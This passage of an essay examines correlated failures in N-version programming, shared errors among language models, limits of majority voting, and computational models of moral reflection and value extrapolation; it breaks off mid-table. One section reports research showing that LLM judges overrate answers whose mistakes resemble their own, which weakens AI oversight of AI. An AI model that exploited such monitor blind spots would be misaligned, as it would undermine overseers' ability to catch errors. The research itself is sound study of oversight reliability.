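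Distance between the programmers did not prevent shared failures. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and one Irvine program failed in all of those cases. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably never have failed together.

Some shared failures came from the same misunderstanding. To check whether three points lie on a line, a program can calculate the angle they form at one of the points. They lie on a line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This is correct in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, which led to wrong answers in borderline cases.

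Voting still helped, as systems of three programs failed in 0.004% of cases on average, compared with 0.07% for single programs. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, consider this result important because people often cite the experiment as a reason not to use N-version programming at all. But if the programs had failed independently, the failure rate for three-program systems would have been about 0.0001%, and some of these systems were less reliable than some single programs.

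### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students argued that the experiment had tested a careless form of the method. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered the critics' objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

The critics thought 200 test cases were far too few for safety-critical software. Knight and Leveson replied that the 200 cases only determined which programs could enter the experiment, and that the students had already tested their own programs. The programs' average failure rate of 0.07% was also much lower than the 27% in one of the critics' experiments, although that experiment may have used harder test cases.

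The critics also reported a different result from a study at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which six teams wrote programs in six languages. Only one identical pair turned up among the 82 faults removed before the final tests. Knight and Leveson answered that a voting system compares outputs, not faults. Many of the programs in their own experiment had failed on the same inputs because of faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the code. They found no evidence that the Los Angeles team had tested whether the failures were independent.

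The critics' third complaint was that a six-page specification left little room for variety, whereas the Los Angeles specification had 64 pages. But the longer specification seems to have allowed less variety. According to Knight and Leveson, it prescribed the algorithms in detail, so the six programs had almost the same design.

A stricter process might well have removed many of the faults, but the critics had no experiment showing that the remaining failures would be independent. The best evidence against them came from a NASA study in which one of the critics, John Kelly, took part. The study tested 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 cases and again rejected independence. Both experiments used small programs written by students, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had set. In 2005, *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version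 Programming*, by Cai, Michael Lyu (one of the original critics) and Vouk, still described the correlation of faults as debatable.

No practical test could show that software is reliable enough for the most demanding uses. American regulators require that critical systems on airliners fail no more than about once in a billion hours. By the standard statistical rule, 99% confidence in that figure would take about 4.6 billion hours of testing without a failure, or half a million years. Testing several programs to a modest standard and multiplying their failure rates would work only if the programs failed independently, and Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify that assumption at such high levels of reliability either.

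### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Programmers who never communicate can still fail together, and Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, gave a mathematical explanation. Imagine all the programs that people might write to a specification, and let θ(x) be the proportion of them that fail on input x. An input with a high θ is hard. If we pick two programs at random, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

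E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E means the average over inputs and Var the variance. The first term on the right is how often the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The second is zero if every input is equally hard. If some inputs are harder than others, it is positive, and separately written programs will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

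Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each program fails on hard inputs half the time and never fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.5% of all inputs. Two programs fail together on a quarter of the hard inputs, or 0.25% of all inputs, which is a hundred times the 0.0025% (0.5% × 0.5%) expected if their failures were independent.

The two programs in this example don't affect each other. On a given hard input, the second program has a 50% chance of failing whether or not the first one fails. But someone who doesn't know which inputs are hard learns from the first program's failure that this input is hard, and should raise the probability that the second will fail from 0.5% to 50%.

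The table shows what happens when programs vote. In every row, a single program fails on 0.5% of inputs.

| Share of inputs that are hard | Chance that a program fails on a hard input | Two programs both fail | Majority of 3 fails | Majority of 9 fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (all equally hard) | 0.5% | 0.0025% | 0.0075% | Almost never |
| 5% | 10% | 0.05% | 0.14% | 0.0045% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.25% | 0.50% | 0.50% |
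| 0.625% | 80% | 0.40% | 0.56% | 0.61% |

Voting corrects errors that only a minority of programs make. It doesn't change the chance of failure on an input that exactly half of them get wrong, and it raises that chance on an input that most of them get wrong. As the number of voters grows, the overall failure rate approaches the share of inputs that most programs get wrong. This share limits voting much as the shared-failure probability, s, limits agreement among models. However, programmers can each make the same mistake independently, without taking a false assumption from a common source.

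Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies across inputs, so they assumed some values. In their main example, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and the hardest inputs cause only 10% of programs to fail. Using five programs then reduces the failure rate about a hundredfold, whereas it would fall more than 100,000-fold if the programs failed independently. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 programs, instead of the five that would be enough if failures were independent.

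The model assumes that all the programs come from the same pool. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered programmers who have to use different methods, such as different languages or ways of testing. An input that is hard to handle with one method may be easier with another. If programs written with method A fail half the time on one 1% of inputs, programs written with method B fail half the time on a different 1%, and neither fails elsewhere, then a program of one kind will never fail on the same input as a program of the other. Programs that failed independently would sometimes fail together.

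Nobody can count on such a good result in practice. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation between methods in data from Knight and Leveson's experiment, and a negative one only in a rather contrived experiment with planted errors. Keeping teams apart can also restrict communication that helps catch mistakes in the requirements. Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 because it would have limited such communication between software and systems engineers.

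### How often language models give the same wrong answer

Language models have made programs easier to write, and *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with writing many versions of a program from one specification. Voting can also be applied to the models' own answers, since several companies train models separately and a user can put the same question to ten of them in a few seconds.

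*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The measure excludes questions that either model gets right, since two accurate models will agree on most of those anyway.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected from random guessing |
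|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

All pairs of models on HuggingFace and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than they would have by guessing at random. Kim and colleagues also asked 20 models to rate how well résumés matched job descriptions. The models' errors, measured against human ratings, were again highly correlated.

More accurate models had more similar errors. On Helm, the fitted equation predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate. The effect was smaller on HuggingFace, a rise from about 40% to 45%.

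Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a different measure. Two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will both be right on 81% of them even if they are independent. With four options per question, they will also choose the same wrong answer on about 0.3%. Goel and colleagues subtract this chance agreement from the observed agreement and divide by the largest value the difference could have:

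similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models in fact agree on 90% of questions, their similarity is (0.90 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. A score of zero means two models are no more alike than independent models of the same accuracy. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to each option. Goel and colleagues compared each of more than 100 publicly downloadable models with models of similar ability from other developers, and found that average similarity rose with capability.

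Both studies date from the first half of 2025, so their models are well behind the best ones of late 2026. Errors in the official answers could also explain part of the trend, which would make it less worrying. If the official answer to a question is wrong, accurate models will tend to give the same correct answer, and the leaderboard will count it as a shared error. Such questions make up a larger share of a model's apparent errors as its real errors become rarer.

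Shared errors matter when one model grades another, because the grader accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without access to the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct. It marked 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's answers as correct, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). The bias extended beyond model families. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy.

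### Whether voting makes language models more accurate

Users of language models can put a question to several models, or to one model many times, and take the most common answer. A single model's answers can vary because it generates text partly at random. Sampling one model repeatedly is standard in competition mathematics.

Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning shows when such a vote should work. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions. On two-thirds of them it gives the right answer 70% of the time, and on the other third only 20%. A single answer is right 53% of the time, and the majority of nine answers is right 61% of the time. More answers can raise this to 67% but no further, because the majority is wrong on the other third of the questions.

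*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in real models. Fifteen small models answered Fermi problems, which ask for rough numerical estimates. When a model answered the same question repeatedly, the random variation in one answer was unrelated to the variation in the next. Across questions, though, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, because the model was consistently too high on some questions and too low on others. The correlation was 0.59 for answers from different models. By the effective-number formula from climate science, 30 answers from one model are equivalent to 1.1 independent estimates and 30 answers from different models to about 1.7, so switching models helped only a little more than asking the same model again.

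*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that, in a mathematics competition, telling a model to vary its approach, such as by trying small cases first or working backwards, did not solve the problem of repeated mistakes. Using a more capable model made more difference.

Votes among different models have also given disappointing results:

- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.
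- In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models that graded answers was worth about 2.2 independent votes and did not do meaningfully better than its best member.
- *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) tested trading signals from language models. The majority of three was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as a single signal, whereas independence predicts 64.9%.

The best single model is a demanding comparison because a user can identify it only by testing the models on questions with known answers. Without such testing, a vote can still be worthwhile if it beats a typical member of the panel. The Colombian study also overstates the lost opportunity. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the study takes to mean that the models collectively know the answers. But on questions with four options, 15 models guessing at random would include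 a correct answer 98.7% of the time.

Some researchers have proposed better ways to combine the answers. *Hidden Clones* (2026) gives each family of related models a single vote, so that a large family cannot outvote the others. This helps only if the families differ in size, and it cannot correct an error that most families make. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses past votes by 28 models to estimate how their errors are correlated, and chooses how many votes to require before accepting an answer. A committee that checks computer code, for example, could require more than a simple majority if accepting bad code is worse than rejecting good code. This method needs cases with known answers.

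*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) proposes examining the models' reasoning instead of counting their answers. Levins did something similar with the growth-rate theorem when he asked why two models agreed. Examining the reasoning could expose a bad argument that most of the models share, unless the checker also finds it convincing.

### Why separately trained models err alike

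Overlapping training data is an obvious possible cause of shared errors. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so a misconception that is common on the web can reach all of them. The evidence is mostly indirect. On HuggingFace, two models of average accuracy from different companies and with different basic designs chose the same wrong answer about 40% of the time, compared with the 13% expected by chance. Something these models have in common must explain the difference, and training data could be part of it. But most companies do not publish their data, so outsiders cannot check whether models that share more data also share more errors.

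There is more direct evidence that related models make similar errors. Kim and colleagues found that sharing a company raised agreement on HuggingFace by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a basic design raised it by about 8. Both effects are smaller than the 27 points by which agreement between unrelated models already exceeds chance. The study of Fermi problems could not detect extra similarity within families. Training methods may also make a model's answers less varied. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which a model's outputs were more uniform than its training data, especially after training on human feedback. Because that finding concerns variety within one model, it does not show that different models converge on the same errors.

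Developers also train models on the outputs of other models. Goel and colleagues studied a case where a weaker model labels examples for a stronger one. Across 12 pairs, the stronger model improved more on tasks where the two had initially differed more. This suggests that it gained knowledge from the weaker model that it had lacked. A model could pick up mistakes in the same way, but the experiment does not show how many of the errors that models share today came from such training.

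In Kim and colleagues' data, a model from Google and one from the company Writer seem more closely connected than most pairs. They were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, and on those they gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time. Shared web text is unlikely to explain this, since most pairs agree far less often. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models, and the agreement alone cannot show what the link might be.

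The questions may explain much of the rest. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores this. Tempting options could also help explain why better models err more alike. As models improve, they stop making careless mistakes, and the errors that remain are increasingly on questions with a tempting wrong answer. Knight and Leveson had suggested something similar about programs, that testing may catch the faults only one programmer makes and leave the ones that many programmers make.

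The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If shared errors come mainly from shared data, a model trained on different text should make different mistakes, as Littlewood and Miller hoped programs written with different methods would. If they come mainly from the questions, such a model may give the same wrong answers. Training several models on deliberately separate data would help show which explanation is right, but neither Kim and colleagues nor Goel and colleagues ran that experiment.

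## Experiments that vary the conditions of moral reflection

When ten language models agree about a point of law, a researcher can look up whether they are right, but there is no comparable source for what people ought to value. Some philosophers and AI researchers instead ask what people would value after ideal reflection. A value extrapolation is a procedure that computes this for a person or group. A perturbed value extrapolation reruns the procedure with a different framing, order of arguments or starting population, much as a modeller reruns a model with a changed assumption.

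### Ideal advisers and the order of lives

According to full-information theories of well-being, what is good for a person is what she would want if she knew everything relevant, including what each life open to her would be like. Ideal-adviser theories add a step, because a fully informed person may not need things that her actual self does. She wouldn't want a map of a city she knows perfectly, but she would want her actual self to have one. The philosopher Peter Railton therefore asked in 1986 what a person's fully informed self would want her actual self to want.

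Learning what a life is like may take more than reading a description of it. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), the philosopher David Sobel objected that no adviser could experience every possible life and then compare them fairly. If she lived through them one after another and remembered them all, she couldn't experience the thousandth as someone who had known no other life would. A life of simple religious devotion, for example, feels different to a person who has already been a film star. If she instead forgot each life before the next began and recovered all the memories at the end, she would have to compare the lives from a single point of view, and it is unclear which one that should be.

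Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that information also changes the person who receives it. Earlier lives may shape an adviser's character, which affects how she reacts to later ones. A different order could therefore lead to different advice, and the theories do not specify an order.

A defender could answer that order matters only when two lives are about equally good, and that a theory of well-being needn't rank such lives precisely. This answer works only if order never changes the ranking when one life is clearly better, which the theories do not guarantee. Fumagalli (2025) defends theories of this kind against recent critics in *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare*.

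### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal for value extrapolation, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), covers all of humanity. Yudkowsky argued that a future superintelligent AI should work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we wish to be, and had developed further together. The AI would act on the wishes that people would share under those conditions.

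In the simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition, as Yudkowsky uses the word, is box B. Harder questions require an imagined Fred who has studied for years, changed his mind about morality and perhaps become more intelligent. Yudkowsky used three terms for what can go wrong along the way:

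- **Spread** is unpredictability in the result. Fred might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things the AI cannot compute.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. Fred might not want a banana if he gets one, but complain if he doesn't.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now. At a short distance he would readily agree, and at a long distance he would find the result incomprehensible.

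Yudkowsky called these quantities ad hoc, but they limit what the AI may do. All three should weaken an instruction to do something faster than they weaken a warning against it. If humanity's volition is too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should stop instead of guessing. It does not have to predict each individual's view, and might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on some proposition.

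One way to estimate spread would be to rerun an extrapolation with the arguments in a different order, but some of the variation could come from the procedure itself. Yudkowsky acknowledged that different initial definitions of volition might lead to different final ones, each best by its own standard, and was willing to accept this if the result was a good world to live in.

The programmers also have to decide whom to include. Yudkowsky would start with everyone now alive and let their extrapolated wishes decide whether to add chimpanzees. That first choice is unusually important because the starting population can change who counts later. Yudkowsky thought it a real possibility that a selfish 80% of humanity would vote to exclude the other 20%.

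Another choice is whether to combine people's wishes before or after extrapolating them. Yudkowsky's AI extrapolates first. A comment in the forum discussion *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* recommends combining first, on the grounds that agreement becomes harder the further one extrapolates.

### A computer model of reflective equilibrium

Philosophers have simulated a much simpler kind of reflection. In the method of reflective equilibrium, which goes back to Nelson Goodman and John Rawls, a person starts with judgments about particular cases and looks for principles that account for them. She then revises both until they agree. A forum comment, *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"*, points out that a person might have several equilibria, depending on the order in which she considers arguments, or none, if her conclusions keep shifting as she reviews the same arguments.

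Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, turned the method into a computer model. The model has a fixed list of sentences and fixed rules about which sentences imply which. An agent's commitments are the sentences it accepts, and its theory is a set of principles from the same list. The agent tries to maximize a score:

score = α_A × account + α_S × systematicity + α_F × faithfulness

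Account measures how closely the commitments match what the theory implies. Systematicity is high if a few principles have many implications. Faithfulness falls as the agent drops or denies its starting commitments. The three weights add up to 1. The agent picks the theory with the best score given its commitments, then the commitments with the best score given that theory, and repeats the two steps until nothing changes.

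*Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel 2023) illustrates the model with a well-known moral problem. An agent starts with three judgments: a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five, and a bystander must not shove a man in front of the trolley to save the five. One available principle is that a person must let five die if saving them requires killing someone. This principle implies the judgments about framing and shoving but contradicts the one about diverting the trolley.

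With Freivogel's weights, the agent adopts the principle and concludes that the bystander may not divert the trolley. Other weights can reverse this result. The table compares adopting the principle with keeping all three judgments as separate principles, first under Freivogel's weights and then under an invented set that gives faithfulness more weight.

| Final view | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Score, weights 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | Score, weights 0.50, 0.05, 0.45 |
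|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the principle; the bystander may not divert the trolley | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Keep all three judgments; reject the principle | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

The agent has the same judgments and arguments in both columns. Only the weights differ, and they determine whether the bystander may divert the trolley. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method requires particular weights, whether the weights depend on the topic, or whether each person may choose her own.

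Even with fixed weights, the outcome can depend on chance. In one of Beisbart and colleagues' examples, sentence 1 implies sentences 3, 4 and 5 and rules out 6, while sentence 2 implies 5, 6 and 7 and rules out 4. An agent that starts by accepting sentences 3 to 7 can build its theory on sentence 1 or on sentence 2. The two final views have equal scores but contradict each other on sentences 4 and 6, and the program chooses between them at random. If the agent starts by rejecting sentence 6, there is no tie and it always adopts sentence 1.

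The process usually finds a good result by its own standard. Of 500 runs from random starting commitments, 95% ended with the highest possible score. In 75% of these, the theory also implied every commitment and nothing else, which Beisbart and colleagues call a full equilibrium. When they varied the weights instead, the figures were 88% and 65%.

### Whether different starting points converge

Critics of reflective equilibrium have long argued that people who start from different judgments will end with different ones. Freivogel tested this with 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments about seven sentences. For each set, two agents started from different random commitments but used the same weights.

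About half of the starting points (13,621) led to at least one full equilibrium. Of these, 77% led to only one. From the other 23%, the same agent could reach different equilibria depending on how the program broke ties. In 2,444 pairs, each agent had exactly one possible equilibrium, and the two agents' equilibria were the same in 648 of those pairs (27%).

Freivogel also used a weaker test, whether the two agents could combine their views without contradiction. At the start, 7% of the pairs could do so, compared with 31% at the end. That increase overstates how far the agents moved towards each other, because the program counts a pair as incompatible whenever one agent's own commitments contradict each other. An agent can therefore make a pair compatible just by removing its own contradictions. Reflection also made 17% of the initially compatible pairs incompatible.

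In another test, Freivogel ran the model from every possible starting point for each of 30 sets of arguments. Typically, 870 starting points reached a full equilibrium, but they led to only 22 different endpoints. This counts against the criticism that reflective equilibrium can justify any set of views. But in all 30 cases, every sentence appeared in at least one endpoint and its negation in another, so the agent could end up accepting or rejecting any given sentence depending on its starting commitments.

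The amount of agreement depended on the weights:

| Weights: account, systematicity, faithfulness | Agents with only one endpoint | Pairs with the same endpoint | Compatible pairs, start and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 83% | 34% | 18%, 57% |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 78% | 31% | 5%, 31% |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 77% | 27% | 7%, 31% |
| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 79% | 24% | 13%, 30% |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 78% | 15% | 13%, 23% |

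Pairs of agents agreed most often when systematicity had the highest weight. Freivogel attributes this to a strong preference for systematic theories, which leaves the agents fewer theories to choose from. Some of the convergence therefore comes from a preference the programmer gave both agents.

Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, compared the original model with three variants. One used a linear scoring function, another limited how far an agent could look for a better view at each step, and the third did both. Across 576,000 combinations of variants, arguments, starting commitments and weights, the results depended so much on details such as the number of sentences that Freivogel and Cacean drew no general conclusion about which variant was best. With a linear function, if account has a higher weight than faithfulness, the view with the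 highest score always has a theory that implies exactly the agent's commitments. The original function does not guarantee this.

These simulations vary the starting views and the weights, but they fall far short of a value extrapolation. Freivogel's seven sentences have no content. The agents learn no new facts, have no feelings about the cases and never talk to each other. The agents also have every argument available from the beginning, so the simulations can't test whether the order of arguments matters.

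### Considering one case at a time

The order of cases can matter in a rival model. In Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, agents consider cases one by one, as philosophers often do with thought experiments. A string of letters describes each case. For example, YYYN describes a case that has the first three of four features and lacks the last. A rule consists of a central case and a tolerance, such as "accept any case that differs from YYYN in at most one feature".

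Some cases come with an intuition that the agent should accept or reject them. When an intuition conflicts with the rule, the agent can change the central case, change the tolerance, ignore the intuition or postpone the decision. The agent never reopens a decided case, and any change to the rule has to fit its earlier decisions.

Suppose an agent with the rule above prefers to change the central case when a conflict arises. It has an intuition that it should accept NYYY and no intuition about YYNN.

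| Order | Verdict on NYYY | Verdict on YYNN |
|---|---|---|
| NYYY first | Accept | Reject |
| YYNN first | Reject | Accept |

If NYYY comes first, the agent moves the centre of its rule to YYYY or NYYN. Both differ from YYNN in two features, so it rejects YYNN. If YYNN comes first, the agent accepts it under the original rule. No central case is within one feature of both YYNN and NYYY, so the agent can't change the rule to accept NYYY as well. It gives up its intuition about NYYY and rejects it. Reversing the order reverses both verdicts, although the agent's method and intuitions are the same.

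Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulations used cases with five features, which allow 128 different equilibria apart from accepting or rejecting everything. If all were equally likely, two agents would reach the same one less than 1% of the time. The simulations varied what the agents had in common, including their intuitions, starting rules and ways of resolving conflicts. Agents tended to diverge when left to themselves, and could still diverge when they had a great deal in common.

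They argue that real people should find it even harder to agree, because the simplifications make equilibrium easier to reach. But a simplification that helps each agent reach some equilibrium may make it harder for two agents to reach the same one. The ban on reopening cases guarantees that an agent finishes, but it makes early decisions permanent. In the example above, an agent that could reconsider YYNN might be able to keep its intuition about NYYY. A value extrapolation that let people return to earlier questions might therefore depend less on the order of the questions.

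Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that real communities reach agreement partly because people influence each other. Their agents, like Freivogel's, worked alone, but Yudkowsky's proposal requires the AI to extrapolate how people would develop together.

### Order and framing effects in people

Experiments with people collect real moral judgments, but only after brief reflection. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave the same hypothetical scenarios in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. In one pair of scenarios, five people can be saved from a runaway vehicle either by diverting it, which kills one person, or by pushing someone into its path. People who judge pushing first tend to judge diverting more harshly.

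The order of the cases affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as those of the other groups. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. This matters for value extrapolation because reflection is supposed to use principles to correct unreliable judgments about cases. If the order influences the principles, it can also influence later judgments based on them.

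Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood objected in 2017 that being influenced by an earlier case isn't always a mistake, since people can learn something relevant from it. Such learning may explain some changes in judgments about individual cases. It explains the changes in principles less well, because the philosophers had all read the same scenarios by the time they answered the questions about principles.

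Schwitzgebel and Cushman's second study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), tested whether more thought would reduce bias in people's judgments. One problem involved a disease that threatens 600 people. Saving 200 of them has the same result as letting 400 die, but people are more willing to choose a guaranteed outcome when it is described in terms of lives saved rather than deaths. Some participants had to wait before answering and were encouraged to consider other versions of the scenario and other ways of describing it.

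The wait did not reduce the effects of order or framing. Philosophers were as susceptible as other academics. The effects were no smaller among participants who said they were experts on the issues or had held a stable opinion before the experiment.

Later work supports the general finding, with some qualifications. In 2014 the Many Labs project repeated the disease experiment with 36 samples and found a smaller framing effect than the original study had. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2022), by Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann, tested five biases and found that expert ethicists were susceptible to some of them but had a slight advantage over other people in some cases.

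These studies show that philosophical training and a short pause do not reliably remove the effects of order and framing, but not what years of study and discussion would do. The experiments also measured participants' answers before they had a chance to learn that the order had influenced them. A participant who learned this might want to correct for it, and Yudkowsky's proposal would take that wish into account.

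### Moral judgments of language models

A researcher can give a language model many versions of the same dilemma without any memory of one version affecting the next. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder did this in *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (2025) and compared the models' answers with those of people in the United States. When a dilemma set the greater good against a moral rule, the models favored inaction more strongly than people did.

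Most of the models were also biased towards answering "no", but the human participants were not. When Cheung and colleagues reworded a dilemma so that "no" meant the opposite choice, these models often reversed their advice. Comparisons of models with and without the additional training that turns them into chatbots suggested that this training caused the biases. Models from different developers could therefore agree on "no" because they were trained similarly, as they can agree on a factual error.

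In *Robustness of Large Language Models in Moral Judgements* (2025), Soyoung Oh and Vera Demberg found that even relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed the models' answers. They concluded that earlier findings about the models' moral preferences were unreliable, because the way researchers presented the options had influenced the answers.

Other researchers have varied whom a model is supposed to represent. Jiseon Kim and colleagues, in *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025), asked models to decide whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. They kept the dilemmas the same and assigned the models personas with different social backgrounds and political views. The decisions varied substantially with the persona, and political identity had the strongest influence. This resembles changing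 the starting population, but a persona is only a short description of a type of person, so the model may give a stereotype of that person's opinion. The experiment also doesn't extrapolate what the person would think after reflection.

A few studies let models discuss a dilemma before they decide. Pratik Sachdeva and Tom van Nuenen, in *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates* (2025), had three models assign blame in 1,000 everyday conflicts that people had described on Reddit. When the models answered at the same time and then saw each other's answers, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in at most about 3% of cases, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed theirs in 28% to 41%. When they answered in turn, GPT and Gemini often conformed to earlier answers, so the order of speakers strongly affected their verdicts. GPT could therefore look very stable or easily influenced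 depending on the format.

Discussion can also push models in a consistent direction. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), Anita Keshmirian and colleagues compared the judgments six models made alone with those they made after discussion in groups of two or three. After discussion, all six were more accepting of directly harming one person to help others. These similar shifts do not show that the new judgments are better, because something about group discussion could move all the models the same way.

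These debates come closer to extended moral reflection than single questions do, but they last only a few rounds and concern isolated dilemmas. The models do not gather new facts or revise a whole system of values. The studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, so the effects may be larger or smaller in current ones.

### Running the whole procedure again

Each of these experiments changes something that a perturbed value extrapolation might also change, but none is such an extrapolation, because none begins with a procedure that works out what people would value after ideal reflection. Yudkowsky described what the procedure should compute and said explicitly that he had not explained how to build it. His version would need a model of each person's mind detailed enough to predict how new knowledge and years of thought would change that mind.

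He also warned against trying many versions. If programmers reject one extrapolation after another until they find a result they like, they are choosing humanity's future themselves. He would allow them about three attempts, which gives them at most 1.6 bits of influence over the result (log₂ 3), and thought they should be extremely reluctant to try sixteen. The warning applies to picking a favourite from the results, so programmers could limit the danger by deciding in advance which versions to run and reporting every result.

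## What agreement among perturbed value extrapolations would show

Suppose programmers build an AI to carry out a value extrapolation. They ask it whether people should use technology to reduce the suffering of wild animals, and it runs the extrapolation 200 times. For each run, the AI randomly picks a wording of the question, an order for the arguments and a starting population, such as a sample of adults from Peru or South Korea. The programmers fixed the lists of options in advance and publish every result, so they cannot select only the results they prefer. All 200 runs produce the answer "yes".

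Levins's division of a model into a common core and a variable part applies to the AI's assumptions as well.

| Assumption | Same in every run? | How a fault in it would affect the results |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the question | No | A misleading phrase affects only the runs that use it |
| Order of the arguments | No | An unlucky order affects only some runs |
| Starting population | No | An unusual sample affects only some runs |
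| Underlying model | Yes | It may simulate everyone's reasoning with the same mistakes |
| The model's training | Yes | It may favour one moral outlook |
| Definition of ideal conditions | Yes | It may include an experience that changes everyone's values in the same way |
| Rule for combining people's values | Yes | A majority rule turns 51% support and 99% support into the same "yes" |
| Test for sameness of answers | Yes | It may count two answers as the same when they differ in something important |

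*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) gives identical moral prompts to versions of the OLMo language models that received different final training. In some settings, the training influenced how the models balanced what is right against what people would actually do. A test of whether answers agree can hide differences. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) describes a 2023 finding that summaries of opinions can leave out minority views and still be similar in meaning. A test based on similar meaning might therefore treat a summary that includes the dissent and one that omits it as the same answer.

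The 200 runs support the claim that the answer hardly depends on what the programmers varied. If more than 1.5% of the possible combinations led to a different answer, 200 random draws would have had over a 95% chance of including at least one of them. This is useful to know because order and framing affect the moral judgments of both philosophers and language models. More runs without a disagreement would strengthen the claim, and 2,000 would lower the 1.5% figure to 0.15%. But the claim covers only the wordings, orders and populations on the programmers' lists.

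### The limit on what more runs can add

Whether "yes" is correct is a separate question, and extra runs soon stop helping to answer it. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance (the shared-failure probability, s) that a fault in the core makes every run end in "yes". If each run has its own 0.3 chance of error, five agreeing runs have a likelihood ratio of 4.95, and the other 195 cannot raise it above 5.

Suppose another team builds a procedure with a completely independent core, which also has a 0.2 chance of such a fault. If "yes" is wrong, both sets of runs can agree on it only if both cores are faulty, apart from a negligible chance that every run went wrong separately. Both cores are faulty with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the limit on the likelihood ratio rises to 25. One run of each procedure, taken together, gives a likelihood ratio of about 5.2, which is more than any number of runs of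 one procedure can reach.

The two teams may still have something in common, such as much of the text they trained their models on. If there is a 0.1 chance that this overlap forces both procedures to answer "yes", the probability of false agreement becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.136, and the limit falls to about 7.

| Procedures that agree on "yes" | Probability of agreement if "yes" is wrong | Limit on the likelihood ratio | Highest probability that "yes" is correct, starting from 0.5 |
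|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.2 | 5 | 0.83 |
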